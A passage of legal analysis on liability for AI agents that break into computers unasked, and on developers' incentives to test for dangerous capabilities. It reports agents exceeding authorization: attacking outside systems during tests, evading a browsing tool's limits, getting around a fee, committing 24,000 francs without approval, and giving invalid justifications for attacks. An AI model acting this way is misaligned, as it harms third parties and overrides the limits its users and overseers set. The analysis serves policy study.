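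Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents could do. That is a good argument for finding later developers reckless, but a weaker one for finding that they acted knowingly. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of AISI's runs, so someone starting one more run would not be practically certain of an attack. Someone starting 20 more would be about 99% certain of at least one, if the rate held. Even so, American tort law generally treats near-certainty as intent only when the likely victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group, so a carmaker does not intend the fatal crashes it can statistically predict.

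In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump directed the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot remove the CFAA's intent requirement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on September 30, but Mills reported two weeks later that nobody had filed criminal charges.

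The table leaves aside the CFAA's requirement of intentional access and applies the general mental states to the people who ran the agents.

| Incident | Purpose or knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Arguable, because the safeguards were reduced, though OpenAI thought the models were contained | Arguable, but the flaw in the link was previously unknown |
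| Anthropic's four intrusions | No | Unlikely, unless someone noticed the connection | Strong if a routine check would have found the misconfiguration |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | No | Arguable, because the institute chose to combine internet access with disabled safeguards | Strong on carelessness, weak on damages |
| OpenAI and government sites | No, on the facts disclosed | Strongest for any run after the July break-in | Depends on what OpenAI changed after July |
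| Anthropic's October cases | No | Weak if the foreseeable harm was minor | Arguable, but with little loss to compensate |

Strict liability would make fault irrelevant in every row, but the victim would still need to have suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents' behavior reached a severity AISI had not anticipated, which is AISI's best defense against recklessness. It is a weaker defense against negligence, which depends on what a reasonable tester would have anticipated. The law firm Pinsent Masons also notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

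### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should hold AI programs to objective standards, because current programs do not have intentions as people do. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by giving a person's job to a program. Under an objective standard, a court might presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, ask whether it behaved with reasonable care, or impose strict liability. A program cannot pay damages, so in practice the standard applies to the people and companies that design, deploy and use it.

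One of the main arguments for intent-based rules comes from defamation law, which requires fault partly so that people are not too frightened to discuss public affairs. Ayres and Balkin also argue that this reason does not apply to a program, because it cannot be frightened. That does not fully answer the argument, since a developer may fear liability and its model may then refuse too often.

Under their objective test, a court would only have to decide whether a model's mistake was reasonable. AISI's investigation illustrates why this is a practical advantage. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July test in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would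 harm real people. A court that treated the model's written reasoning as its state of mind might conclude that it had made an honest mistake, which is a defense to most crimes of intent.

The Constitution restricts presumptions of intent in criminal cases. The Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the state has to prove intent. Prosecutors therefore could not use such a presumption to convict an engineer of hacking. Congress could create a new offense that requires only recklessness or negligence, but it would face objections to imprisoning people for carelessness.

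### Treating the agent like an employee

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, and suggested replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents. The result, he said, would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted by Johnson).

If an employee had caused the harm, the company could also be liable under vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. American corporations can also be guilty of crimes that employees commit on the job at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so courts would have to extend these rules by analogy.

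An employer's liability for harm an employee causes depends on how far the employee strayed from the job. If a delivery driver takes a slightly longer route and hits someone, the employer pays. If the driver abandons the deliveries to visit a friend, which lawyers call a frolic, the employer usually does not. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes using an agent's logs to find the point where it left the task its user had authorized. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The man had authorized the agent to approach people, but Yao considers the sponsorship a separate commitment that the agent should have presented to the man first.

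The idea of a frolic fits the break-ins less well. An employee on a frolic is pursuing private business, whereas Mythos 5 attacked the software project while trying to complete the challenge AISI had set. Courts often hold employers liable when an employee breaks the law to complete assigned work. By that reasoning, the agent in the hospital example was within the scope of its work, because it was still looking for prices.

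It is unclear who would count as the employer. The company that wanted the price list assigned the task, but it could not retrain the model or inspect its safeguards. If only that company is liable, it may have no money to compensate the patients, and liability would give the developer no reason to make its agents safer. If only the developer is liable, it must pay for harm from tasks it never saw, including some that a careful customer would not have given to an agent. Courts could make both liable, but they would then need a way to divide the damages.

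Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by the agent. The wrong is easy to identify when the agent does something that would be hacking if a person did it, at least if the court ignores intent. It is harder to identify when the agent is careless, because the court has to choose a standard to compare it with. A model reads far faster than a reasonable human accountant but invents sources more often. Ramakrishnan gives this "baseline problem" as one of his reasons for rejecting vicarious liability.

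### Behavior that would be a crime if a person did it

Ramakrishnan would keep the focus on the developer's own carelessness and change negligence law in two ways. The first concerns the duty of care. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss or distress, so a company that spends heavily on investigating a break-in, or a volunteer whom an agent harasses through fake accounts, may have no claim even if the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to such losses when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Developers would then have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be fraud, extortion or hacking if a person did it.

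Courts have limited claims for financial loss with good reason, because one careless act can cost a huge number of people money. If an agent disables a large cloud provider, thousands of businesses lose a day's sales. A developer held liable for those losses after one mistake deserves more sympathy than a human hacker would. Restricting the duty to conduct that resembles serious wrongdoing reduces the number of cases but not the size of the largest one.

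His second change would make negligence easier to prove. Normally a plaintiff must identify something the defendant did carelessly. Product liability law has an exception for obvious malfunctions that lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, much as the jury inferred carelessness from the exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Ramakrishnan would add a similar rule to negligence law. If a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could go to trial without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still show the jury what precautions it took, and might win.

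This rule would help Hugging Face more than it would help most victims of misuse. If someone tells a model to attack a hospital and it does, the attack does not show that the model malfunctioned. But when nobody asked for a break-in, the agent's log may be nearly all the evidence the victim needs. The developer could reply that the user's reckless instructions caused the break-in, so the log would have to include those instructions too.

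Anthropic's October report contains some harder cases. Running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw looks like hacking. Using a URL shortener to evade a browsing tool's limits breaks the developer's rule for its own product, but a person who did it would probably commit no crime. Getting around a fee to reach data is somewhere between the two, depending on how the website was protected and what its terms said. Judges would have to decide how closely an agent's act must resemble a human offense.

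There is also a problem with inferring carelessness from the attack. An exploding bottle suggests carelessness because bottles from careful factories rarely explode. Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to those for Mythos 5 in models from other companies. If even carefully trained agents sometimes attack outsiders, one attack is weak evidence that its developer was less careful than the rest. The victim can answer that the whole industry may be careless, and that releasing an agent with this tendency was itself unreasonable. A jury might well agree, but it would then be judging the decision to release the agent rather than inferring a hidden mistake from the break-in.

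### What lawmakers have done

California enacted the first statute about autonomous AI behavior, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to civil suits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

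The law therefore removes a defense without creating a new kind of liability. The company in the hospital example could not defend itself by blaming the agent, but it could argue that nobody would expect a search for prices to lead to a break-in. Yao points out that AB 316 also leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

Senator Hawley, a sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would amend the CFAA to cover companies that develop or run AI agents, with civil and criminal penalties. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley wanted the bill to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

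The terms Mills describes are stricter on developers than that. A developer would be liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. This is close to negligence combined with constructive knowledge. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about its models' hacking skills, since it was testing those skills when the models reached Hugging Face, so the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Such a standard is normal in a civil suit but unusually harsh for a crime.

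The bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The word "recklessly" could cause trouble in court. If it describes the operator, the prosecutor must show that a person disregarded the risk. If it describes the agent, a court must decide whether software can consciously disregard anything, a difficulty Ayres and Balkin want to avoid. The bill does not appear to have advanced since October.

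Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The victims of a rogue agent are usually third parties. Neither Hugging Face nor the hospital in the example agreed to let the agent in, and neither could have protected itself through a contract with the developer.

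Ohm went furthest, telling the senators that criminal law has a place but that having to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit its use. Roll Call reports that he thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already hold developers accountable in civil courts. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also suggested amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The act already allows some civil suits, but only over a violation of the statute, so for now a victim of an agent has the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor.

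Ohm recommended holding both developers and deployers strictly liable for serious physical injury or death connected to an AI-related cyber incident. The general objections to strict liability are weaker here than for misuse, because a break-in that nobody asked for has few benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Under his proposal, the hospital's seriously injured patients could recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. Hugging Face and the software maintainer suffered no physical injury, so they would need to use the amended hacking statute or win a negligence claim.

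## Which standard gives developers a reason to test for dangerous capabilities?

Liability rules determine who pays after a model helps an attacker or breaks into a computer without being asked to. They also affect whether the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities beforehand. Capability evaluations cost money, can delay a release, and may show that the model needs expensive safeguards. A victim's lawyer can also use the test records in court. A developer that cares only about its own costs will test only if it expects testing to reduce its liability by enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

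### What the law demands of someone who never looked

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analyzed whether someone who does not know how dangerous an activity is will find out before deciding how careful to be. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he concluded that strict liability leads people to seek information exactly when it is worth having. A strictly liable person pays for the investigation, the precautions and any harm that still happens, so the choice that costs them least also costs society least.

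Under negligence, the result depends on what the court expects of someone who did not investigate. Bajtelsmit and Thistle compare four versions of the rule:

- **Complete negligence.** Failing to investigate is itself negligent, so the person pays for any harm, however careful they were otherwise.
- **Unconditional negligence.** The court requires the precautions an informed person would have taken, even if the investigation would have cost more than it was worth.
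- **Conditional negligence.** The court requires those precautions only if the investigation was worth its cost.
- **Actual-information negligence.** The court judges people by what they in fact knew.

American negligence law is closest to the conditional version, because liability depends on what a reasonable developer would have known. The actual-information version, under which liability depends on what the developer did know, works much more like an intent-based standard and can reward developers for staying ignorant.

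### A test that costs $3 million

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would cause expected harm of $100 million, or $10 million if the developer added safeguards costing $20 million. A test costs $3 million and reliably reveals the danger. (All the amounts below are in millions of dollars.)

The developer should test, because testing has the lowest expected cost to society. Without a test or safeguards, the expected harm is 20% of 100, or 20. With a test, society pays 3 and has a 20% chance of bearing another 30 in safeguards and remaining harm, for an expected total of 9. Adding safeguards without testing would cost 22, because most of the money would go to safeguarding a harmless model.

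The table shows what the developer expects to pay. The first two columns of figures assume victims can always prove their case. The last two assume victims succeed 40% of the time against a developer that did not test and 90% of the time against one that did, because the test records help them prove their case.

| Standard | Untested, all harm proved | Tested, all harm proved | Untested, 40% proved | Tested, 90% proved |
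|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Negligence, judged by what a test would have shown | 20 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Strict liability | 20 | 9 | 8 | 8.8 |

If liability requires actual knowledge, a developer that doesn't test for dangerous capabilities pays nothing, because it doesn't know about them. Testing would cost it 3, plus a 20% chance of having to spend 20 on safeguards to avoid liability, for an expected total of 7, so it does not test.

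If all harm is proved, testing lowers a developer's costs under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that skips the test expects to pay 20, while one that tests and adds safeguards when necessary has taken reasonable care and pays 7. Under strict liability, the developer that tests must also pay for the harm that safeguards do not prevent, which raises its cost to 9.

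Negligence gives developers a slightly stronger incentive to test than strict liability does, and that incentive can be too strong. If the test cost 15 instead of 3, the total cost to society would be 21 with testing and 20 without it. A strictly liable developer would skip the test, but a developer under unconditional negligence would run it, because testing would cost the company only 19. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Kaplow and Shavell made the same criticism of negligence in 1992. A court can avoid the problem by first asking whether the test was worth running.

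Actual-information negligence gives the same figures here as a knowledge standard. Safeguards on an untested model cost 20 and prevent only 18 of expected harm, so a careful developer that hasn't tested its model would leave them out and owe nothing. If safeguards cost 15, however, that developer would have to add them to every untested model. Testing would then save money, because testing and adding safeguards only where needed would have an expected cost of 3 plus 20% of 15, or 6, instead of 15. Actual-information negligence can therefore reward testing when safeguards cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent on an untested model.

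Under a recklessness standard, the result depends partly on whether the developer was aware of the risk. This developer knows the chance of serious danger is one in five, so a court might decide that refusing to spend 3 on a test was a conscious and unjustifiable disregard of that risk. The figures would then resemble those for negligence. If the developer had never thought about the danger, they would resemble those for knowledge.

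### When the test results help the victims

Ramakrishnan thinks tort law gives companies a reason not to gather evidence about their own products. A company can point to its tests as proof of care, but the same records may help plaintiffs prove causation. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

The last two columns of the table show how weaker proof affects the incentive to test. An untested developer now expects to pay only 40% of 20, or 8, under either negligence or strict liability. Testing is still cheaper under negligence, because a developer that tests and takes reasonable care expects to pay 7 however strong the victims' evidence is. Under strict liability, a developer that tests expects to pay 8.8, which is 3 plus 20% of 29 (20 for safeguards and 9 for the remaining harm that victims can prove). Not testing is therefore cheaper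 under strict liability.

We can calculate the switching points from the same figures. Let *q* be the probability that victims can prove their case against a developer that has not tested its model. That developer expects to pay 20*q*.

- Under negligence, testing pays if 20*q* is more than 7, so *q* must be above 0.35.
- Under strict liability, testing pays if 20*q* is more than 8.8, so *q* must be above 0.44.

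Strict liability therefore gives a worse incentive only when *q* is between 0.35 and 0.44, because both standards reward testing above that range and neither does below it. Even if the records did not help victims, *q* would have to be about 0.39 for strict liability to reward testing. Most of the problem comes from how hard it is to prove a case against a developer that never tested, and only part of it from the records.

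Under negligence, victims of an untested model have to prove that a reasonable developer would have tested it, a problem the table leaves out. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, doubts that courts are good at judging research decisions, because they must reconstruct the chance of success, its value and its cost as they were at the time. A drug company may ignore an opportunity to develop a safer substitute if it believes that no court will learn about it. Investigating could create the evidence that the opportunity existed.

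When *q* is 0.4, the difficulty of proving that the developer should have tested the model can easily remove the advantage of negligence. If more than one in eight victims who can prove everything else fail to prove this, a developer that skips testing expects to pay less than 7 and has no reason to test. Strict liability does not require this proof. The better standard therefore depends on whether it is harder to prove that the model contributed to the harm or that the developer should have tested it.

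Punitive damages make testing less attractive. Suppose *q* is 0.5, so that a strictly liable developer expects to pay 10 without testing and 8.8 with it. If test records led juries to add punitive damages worth 70% of the compensation, a developer that tested would expect to pay slightly more than 10. A developer that responded to a bad result with good safeguards should not face punitive damages, but it may not trust a jury to agree. Ramakrishnan also expects evidence of fault to increase awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both kinds of award, but he thinks this would do too much harm, since ordinary compensation may already be too low to make companies careful.

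Ramakrishnan points out that the same incentive can affect how a developer releases its model, because an open-weight release leaves no usage logs to link the model to an attack. If victims could prove 90% of the harm from a hosted model but only 40% of the harm from an open-weight one, a strictly liable developer could pay less in damages for the open release even if it doubled the harm. Under negligence, the developer would also have to consider that a court might find the more dangerous form of release unreasonable.

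### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the developer wants to minimize its average cost, can pay any judgment, and knows all the figures in advance. It also assumes that the test is always accurate, and that courts judge reasonable care correctly and make a negligent developer that did not test pay for all the harm. If courts excluded the 10 of harm that safeguards would not have prevented, the developer's cost without testing would fall from 8 to 7.2. The developer would still save money by testing under a negligence standard, but only slightly.

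The example also leaves out insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer to stay ignorant if it can insure against its average risk, because learning that its product is dangerous would raise its premium. A strictly liable developer that did not test could buy full coverage for a fair premium of 20. If it tested, it would pay 3 for a safe model or 33 for a dangerous one, including safeguards and the new premium, for an average of 9. It would stay ignorant only if avoiding the uncertainty about which amount it would pay were worth more than 11. That seems unlikely for a large company, and insurers could reduce the uncertainty by offering a rebate to customers that test and take the right precautions.

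The values of *q* are the most doubtful part of the example. In a misuse case, victims have to show that the attacker used this model, that the model made a difference, and that the developer is legally responsible despite the attacker's choice. If they had an independent 70% chance of succeeding on each point, *q* would be only 0.34. Neither negligence nor strict liability would then give the developer a reason to test.

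### Toxic chemicals and companies that police themselves

The concern about test records is older than AI. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) criticizes the rule that victims must prove that a chemical caused their illness. If nobody has studied whether the chemical can cause that disease, they usually cannot prove it. The manufacturer is often best placed to do the research, but if it finds a danger, it supplies the evidence that the victims lacked.

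Wagner wanted courts to relieve victims of that burden when a manufacturer had not done basic safety tests. In the AI example, such a rule might raise *q* from 0.4 to 0.9. A strictly liable developer would then expect to pay 18 if it did not test and 8.8 if it did, so it would test.

A presumption against developers that skip tests might make them pay for harm their products did not cause. Manufacturers of silicone breast implants faced thousands of claims over autoimmune disease, but later research found no convincing link. A carelessly designed presumption could make every AI developer that skipped a test liable for the same attack. A court could limit the presumption to whether the model was capable enough to help with the attack, and still require victims to show that the attacker used it.

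Test records probably matter less for AI than for chemicals. Research on a slow-acting chemical may take decades, but showing that malicious software shut down a hospital's computers doesn't require a long study. An expert witness can also test the model after the attack if the same version is still available. If outside testing let victims prove 60% of their cases against developers that hadn't tested their models, strict liability would comfortably reward testing. But developers can withdraw or change a hosted model, and often only they can test it with its safeguards turned off.

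Wagner returned to the subject in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), arguing that companies should have to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning, as well as disclose what they already know. She builds on fellow law professor Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court can make a defendant pay for research into the harm it may have caused.

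Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) describes a similar problem in criminal law when companies are liable for their employees' crimes regardless of how well they supervised them. Monitoring employees deters some crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn about the rest. If the second effect is larger, a company can reduce its expected penalties by monitoring less.

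Arlen's argument applies to AI most clearly when safeguards are weak. In the example, a strictly liable developer that doesn't test a dangerous model expects to pay 40% of 100, or 40, in damages. If it tested and its safeguards only halved the harm, it would expect to pay 90% of 50, or 45, plus the cost of the test and the safeguards. The incentive to test is therefore weakest for the dangers that developers know least about preventing.

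### Records as a defense

*Catastrophic Liability* argues instead that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. It cites research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, whose work with judges, attorneys and insurers supported the view that good records of risk management can greatly reduce a company's liability. Such records can also make insurance and financing easier to obtain. The paper also cites aviation, where developers must document their work throughout the software's life, and argues that this has helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

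This evidence is encouraging but comes from heavily regulated industries. Nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers must keep safety records, so their experience shows that good records are better than bad ones, but not that they are better than none. Ramakrishnan notes that regulators often push manufacturers of dangerous products to test and disclose, and he finds no comparable regime for AI.

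The negligence figures support the argument in *Catastrophic Liability*. A developer that tests, adds adequate safeguards and can prove both should win its case, while one with no records has little to show a jury. The paper also cites a 1932 decision that a tugboat's owner failed to take reasonable care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs did not have one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo it could have saved. By that reasoning, a developer could hardly defend skipping a test that costs 3 and saves 14, even if its competitors skipped it too.

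A developer loses much of this protection if its records show that it tested badly or ignored the results. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI answered that GPT-4o had passed its safety tests and cited a scorecard it had published. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. No court has decided which account is right.

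These allegations give a developer a reason to test properly if it tests at all. They may also make it cautious about what employees write down. Staff who object to a rushed evaluation help the company make a better decision, but their emails could become the plaintiff's best evidence.

### What negligence suits bring to light

Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira defend negligence for a different reason in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022). To prove negligence, plaintiffs have to investigate what a company knew, what precautions it considered and why it rejected them. Under strict liability, they can win without learning much of this. The information from negligence suits can hurt a company's reputation and lead regulators to act, so it may deter carelessness more than the damages do.

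Some evidence supports this. Ramakrishnan cites one study that found that private lawyers sometimes played a direct part in starting car recalls, and several others that found that reputational harm deters companies more than the money they lose in court.

Even a modest effect on reputation could change the earlier result. When *q* is 0.4, testing costs a strictly liable developer 0.8 more than not testing. A dangerous untested model leads to a successful suit 8% of the time (20% × 40%). If each of those suits also cost the developer 10 in lost reputation by revealing that it had never tested, the difference would disappear. But under strict liability, plaintiffs would have less reason to uncover the lack of testing.

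Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has force, but he would still let victims of an obvious malfunction reach a jury without specific evidence of carelessness. He thinks it may be wrong to make people with good claims bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He also doubts that much information would be lost, because plaintiffs who want punitive damages will investigate anyway. The *Raine* complaint supports him, because the plaintiffs' lawyers looked for evidence of a rushed launch even though they also claimed strict product liability.

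Publicity can also discourage testing. A company may lose more customers over a memo that warned of a danger than over a test it never ran. Jacob and Shapira's effect therefore helps most when lawyers, journalists and the public treat a failure to test as a scandal in itself.

### Why developers publish dangerous results

Leading developers publish many of their test records, which is surprising if those records are a liability. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, companies disclose good results and withhold bad ones. Consumers become suspicious of a company that discloses nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, companies cannot hide bad results, so testing is worth less to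 them and they do less of it. Either policy can be better for society, depending on whether the public gains more from complete disclosure or from the extra testing that voluntary disclosure encourages.

In the model, the people at risk are the company's customers. Under strict liability, these customers are compensated for any harm, so they do not care about the risk and the two disclosure policies have the same effect. But many victims of AI misuse, like the hospital's patients, are not customers, so if a developer stays silent, their suspicion puts little pressure on it.

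Evidence that a general-purpose model is dangerous can also help its developer sell it, whereas a chemical manufacturer gets no such benefit from announcing that its solvent causes cancer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic was warning of a danger, but it was also telling companies with software to protect that the model was extremely good at finding flaws.

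That explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic also published the four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems, even though doing so was unlikely to promote its products. The company may have wanted to warn others, keep the trust of its employees and regulators, or reveal the incidents before someone else did. Such disclosures also carried fairly little legal risk, since the incidents had apparently injured nobody. Ramakrishnan warns against assuming either that AI companies care only about their own interests or that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers of dangerous products.

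Developers also have legal reasons to publish their test results. Results released before an accident are more convincing evidence of care than results produced after it, and California and New York require frontier developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic misuse. But published results are an unreliable guide to how much testing happens, because outsiders rarely learn about tests a company considered and decided not to run.

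Plaintiffs can also try to use developers' public warnings as evidence that the companies took the dangers of their technology seriously. For example, in 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Such warnings are weaker evidence than test results. An executive who says that AI could be catastrophic shows awareness of a general risk, but not awareness that a particular model can attack a hospital. The warnings could still make it harder for a company to argue that nobody in its position would have thought to test. A developer could avoid creating this evidence by no longer warning the public, which would be easier, and harder for outsiders to notice, than cancelling its evaluations.

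## Can the law reach a developer that avoids finding out?

A developer that stays ignorant to reduce its liability may still be liable under an intent-based standard, because courts treat willful blindness as knowledge. The doctrine covers a developer that strongly suspects its model is dangerous and takes steps to avoid confirming it, but not one that never thought about the danger. To hold the latter liable, a court has to ask what the developer should have known, a standard called constructive knowledge.

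### A copied deep fryer and a secret compartment

In the leading case on willful blindness, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the French company SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one locally and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Its president knew that goods made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents that its fryer might infringe, but did not tell him it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and issued a letter clearing the product.

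A company that induces others to infringe a patent is liable only if it knows that their acts are infringement. The Supreme Court decided by eight votes to one that willful blindness satisfies this requirement. Its opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, sets a two-part test:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate steps to avoid learning that fact.

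The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court found this test too weak because it required neither a high probability of infringement nor any active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, because the justices could imagine no reason for hiding the copying from the lawyer except to make a later denial plausible.

The Court drew on criminal cases such as *United States v. Jewell* (1976). According to Quimbee's *United States v. Jewell*, Jewell drove from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat, and testified that he did not know it was there. The trial judge told jurors they could convict him if he was ignorant only because he had consciously avoided the truth, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction,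 *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, has the same two parts as the *Global-Tech* test. Under the instruction, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed there were no drugs, or was simply careless or foolish. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defense.

The Model Penal Code's rule on high probability, Section 2.02(7), is broader, because it applies even if the defendant took no steps to avoid the truth. But it covers only facts that already exist, so a suspicion that someone will attack a hospital does not count as knowledge of the attack under the rule.

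Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Jewell* as an appeals judge and in *Global-Tech* 35 years later. In the second dissent, he argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that how much blame it deserves may depend on why the person stayed ignorant. A developer can have a respectable reason for not looking, such as the risk that a realistic test of whether a model can design a pathogen would itself produce dangerous instructions. The Ninth Circuit makes some allowance for such reasons by letting trial judges tell jurors that someone who failed to investigate out of concern for safety did not act deliberately.

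### Four developers that did not find out

Suppose a statute prohibits knowingly releasing a model that can shut down a hospital's computers. Four developers each release such a model, and none has a finished report showing that its model can do this.

| What the developer did | Believed the capability highly probable? | Took deliberate steps to avoid learning? | Result under a knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|
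| Cancelled a test after alarming early results | Depends on how alarming they were | Yes, unless it had another reason to cancel | Liable if the early results were strong enough |
| Let its lawyers limit what staff wrote down | Yes, because staff saw the results | Not necessary | Liable, if victims or prosecutors can prove what staff knew |
| Tested only with weak methods | Usually not | Only if it chose them in order to find nothing | Usually escapes |
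| Never thought of the risk | No | No | Escapes |

The developer that cancelled its test is closest to Pentalpha. If the model had already broken into most of the simulated hospitals by the third day, a jury could find actual knowledge without relying on willful blindness. But if the model had completed only the first few steps of an attack, the executives might have put the chance of a full capability at 30%, which is alarming but hardly the high probability that willful blindness requires. The developer in the earlier testing example, which thought its model 20% likely to be dangerous, would also escape liability, however bad its reasons for not testing. A knowledge rule therefore gives developers a reason to cancel a test at the first sign of danger. A recklessness rule would not give them that reason, because a 30% chance can easily be a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

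A developer whose lawyers limit what gets written down creates less evidence but does not avoid knowledge, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. Attorney-client privilege often keeps the lawyers' advice confidential, but it does not cover the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can ask the engineers under oath what they saw.

The developer is harder to hold liable if its lawyers also keep the results from the executives who approve the release. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew about a customer's unreported cash withdrawals. Other courts have been reluctant to allow this when a crime requires a particular intent. The executives might count as willfully blind if they suspected what the results were and arranged not to hear them.

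The third developer tests the model with its safeguards on, gives it no tools and asks each question once. The model refuses, and the developer concludes that it is safe. If the staff sincerely believe this, they lack the belief that *Global-Tech* requires. If they know the test could not have found the capability, the test resembles Pentalpha's patent search, a genuine search by a lawyer who lacked the one fact he needed. Their knowledge is hard to prove because a deliberately weak test can look identical to an honest but poor one.

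Plaintiffs have begun to make a related accusation. Ramakrishnan cites a complaint in which First County Bank alleges that Microsoft, through a joint safety board, approved the release of GPT-4o while fully aware that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. Even if that is true, Microsoft could have known the testing was cut short without believing that the model would fail a longer test.

A developer that never thought of the risk acted neither knowingly nor recklessly. One that suspected a risk but failed to investigate may be reckless, but some courts would not call it willfully blind. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a landlord had rented a house to gamblers and could have seen what they were doing by making a detour on his way to work. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the willful blindness doctrine did not cover his failure to make the detour, but would have covered changing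 his usual route to avoid passing the house. By that reasoning, a developer that cancels a scheduled test is in a much worse legal position than one that never schedules a test.

Even the first developer's willful blindness counts only as knowledge of a capability. It would not make the developer an accomplice to the attack, since *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* require much more than knowing that customers could misuse a product.

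### Holding the manufacturer to an expert's knowledge

A constructive knowledge standard covers all four developers, because a court does not need to decide what any of them believed. The classic American case is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1973. Clarence Borel had installed asbestos insulation in Texas for more than 30 years and developed asbestosis and a fatal cancer. He knew that the dust was unpleasant but not that it could kill him. The manufacturers argued that they had not known of the danger to insulation workers either.

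The court held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field. A manufacturer had to keep up with scientific discoveries, and the court presumed that it knew what it would have learned from the literature. A manufacturer also had to test its product in proportion to the danger, and could not wait for others to warn of it. There was evidence that none of the defendants had ever tested the effect of its products on insulation workers. Outside researchers led by Irving Selikoff examined such workers in the New York area in the 1960s and found signs of asbestosis in almost half.

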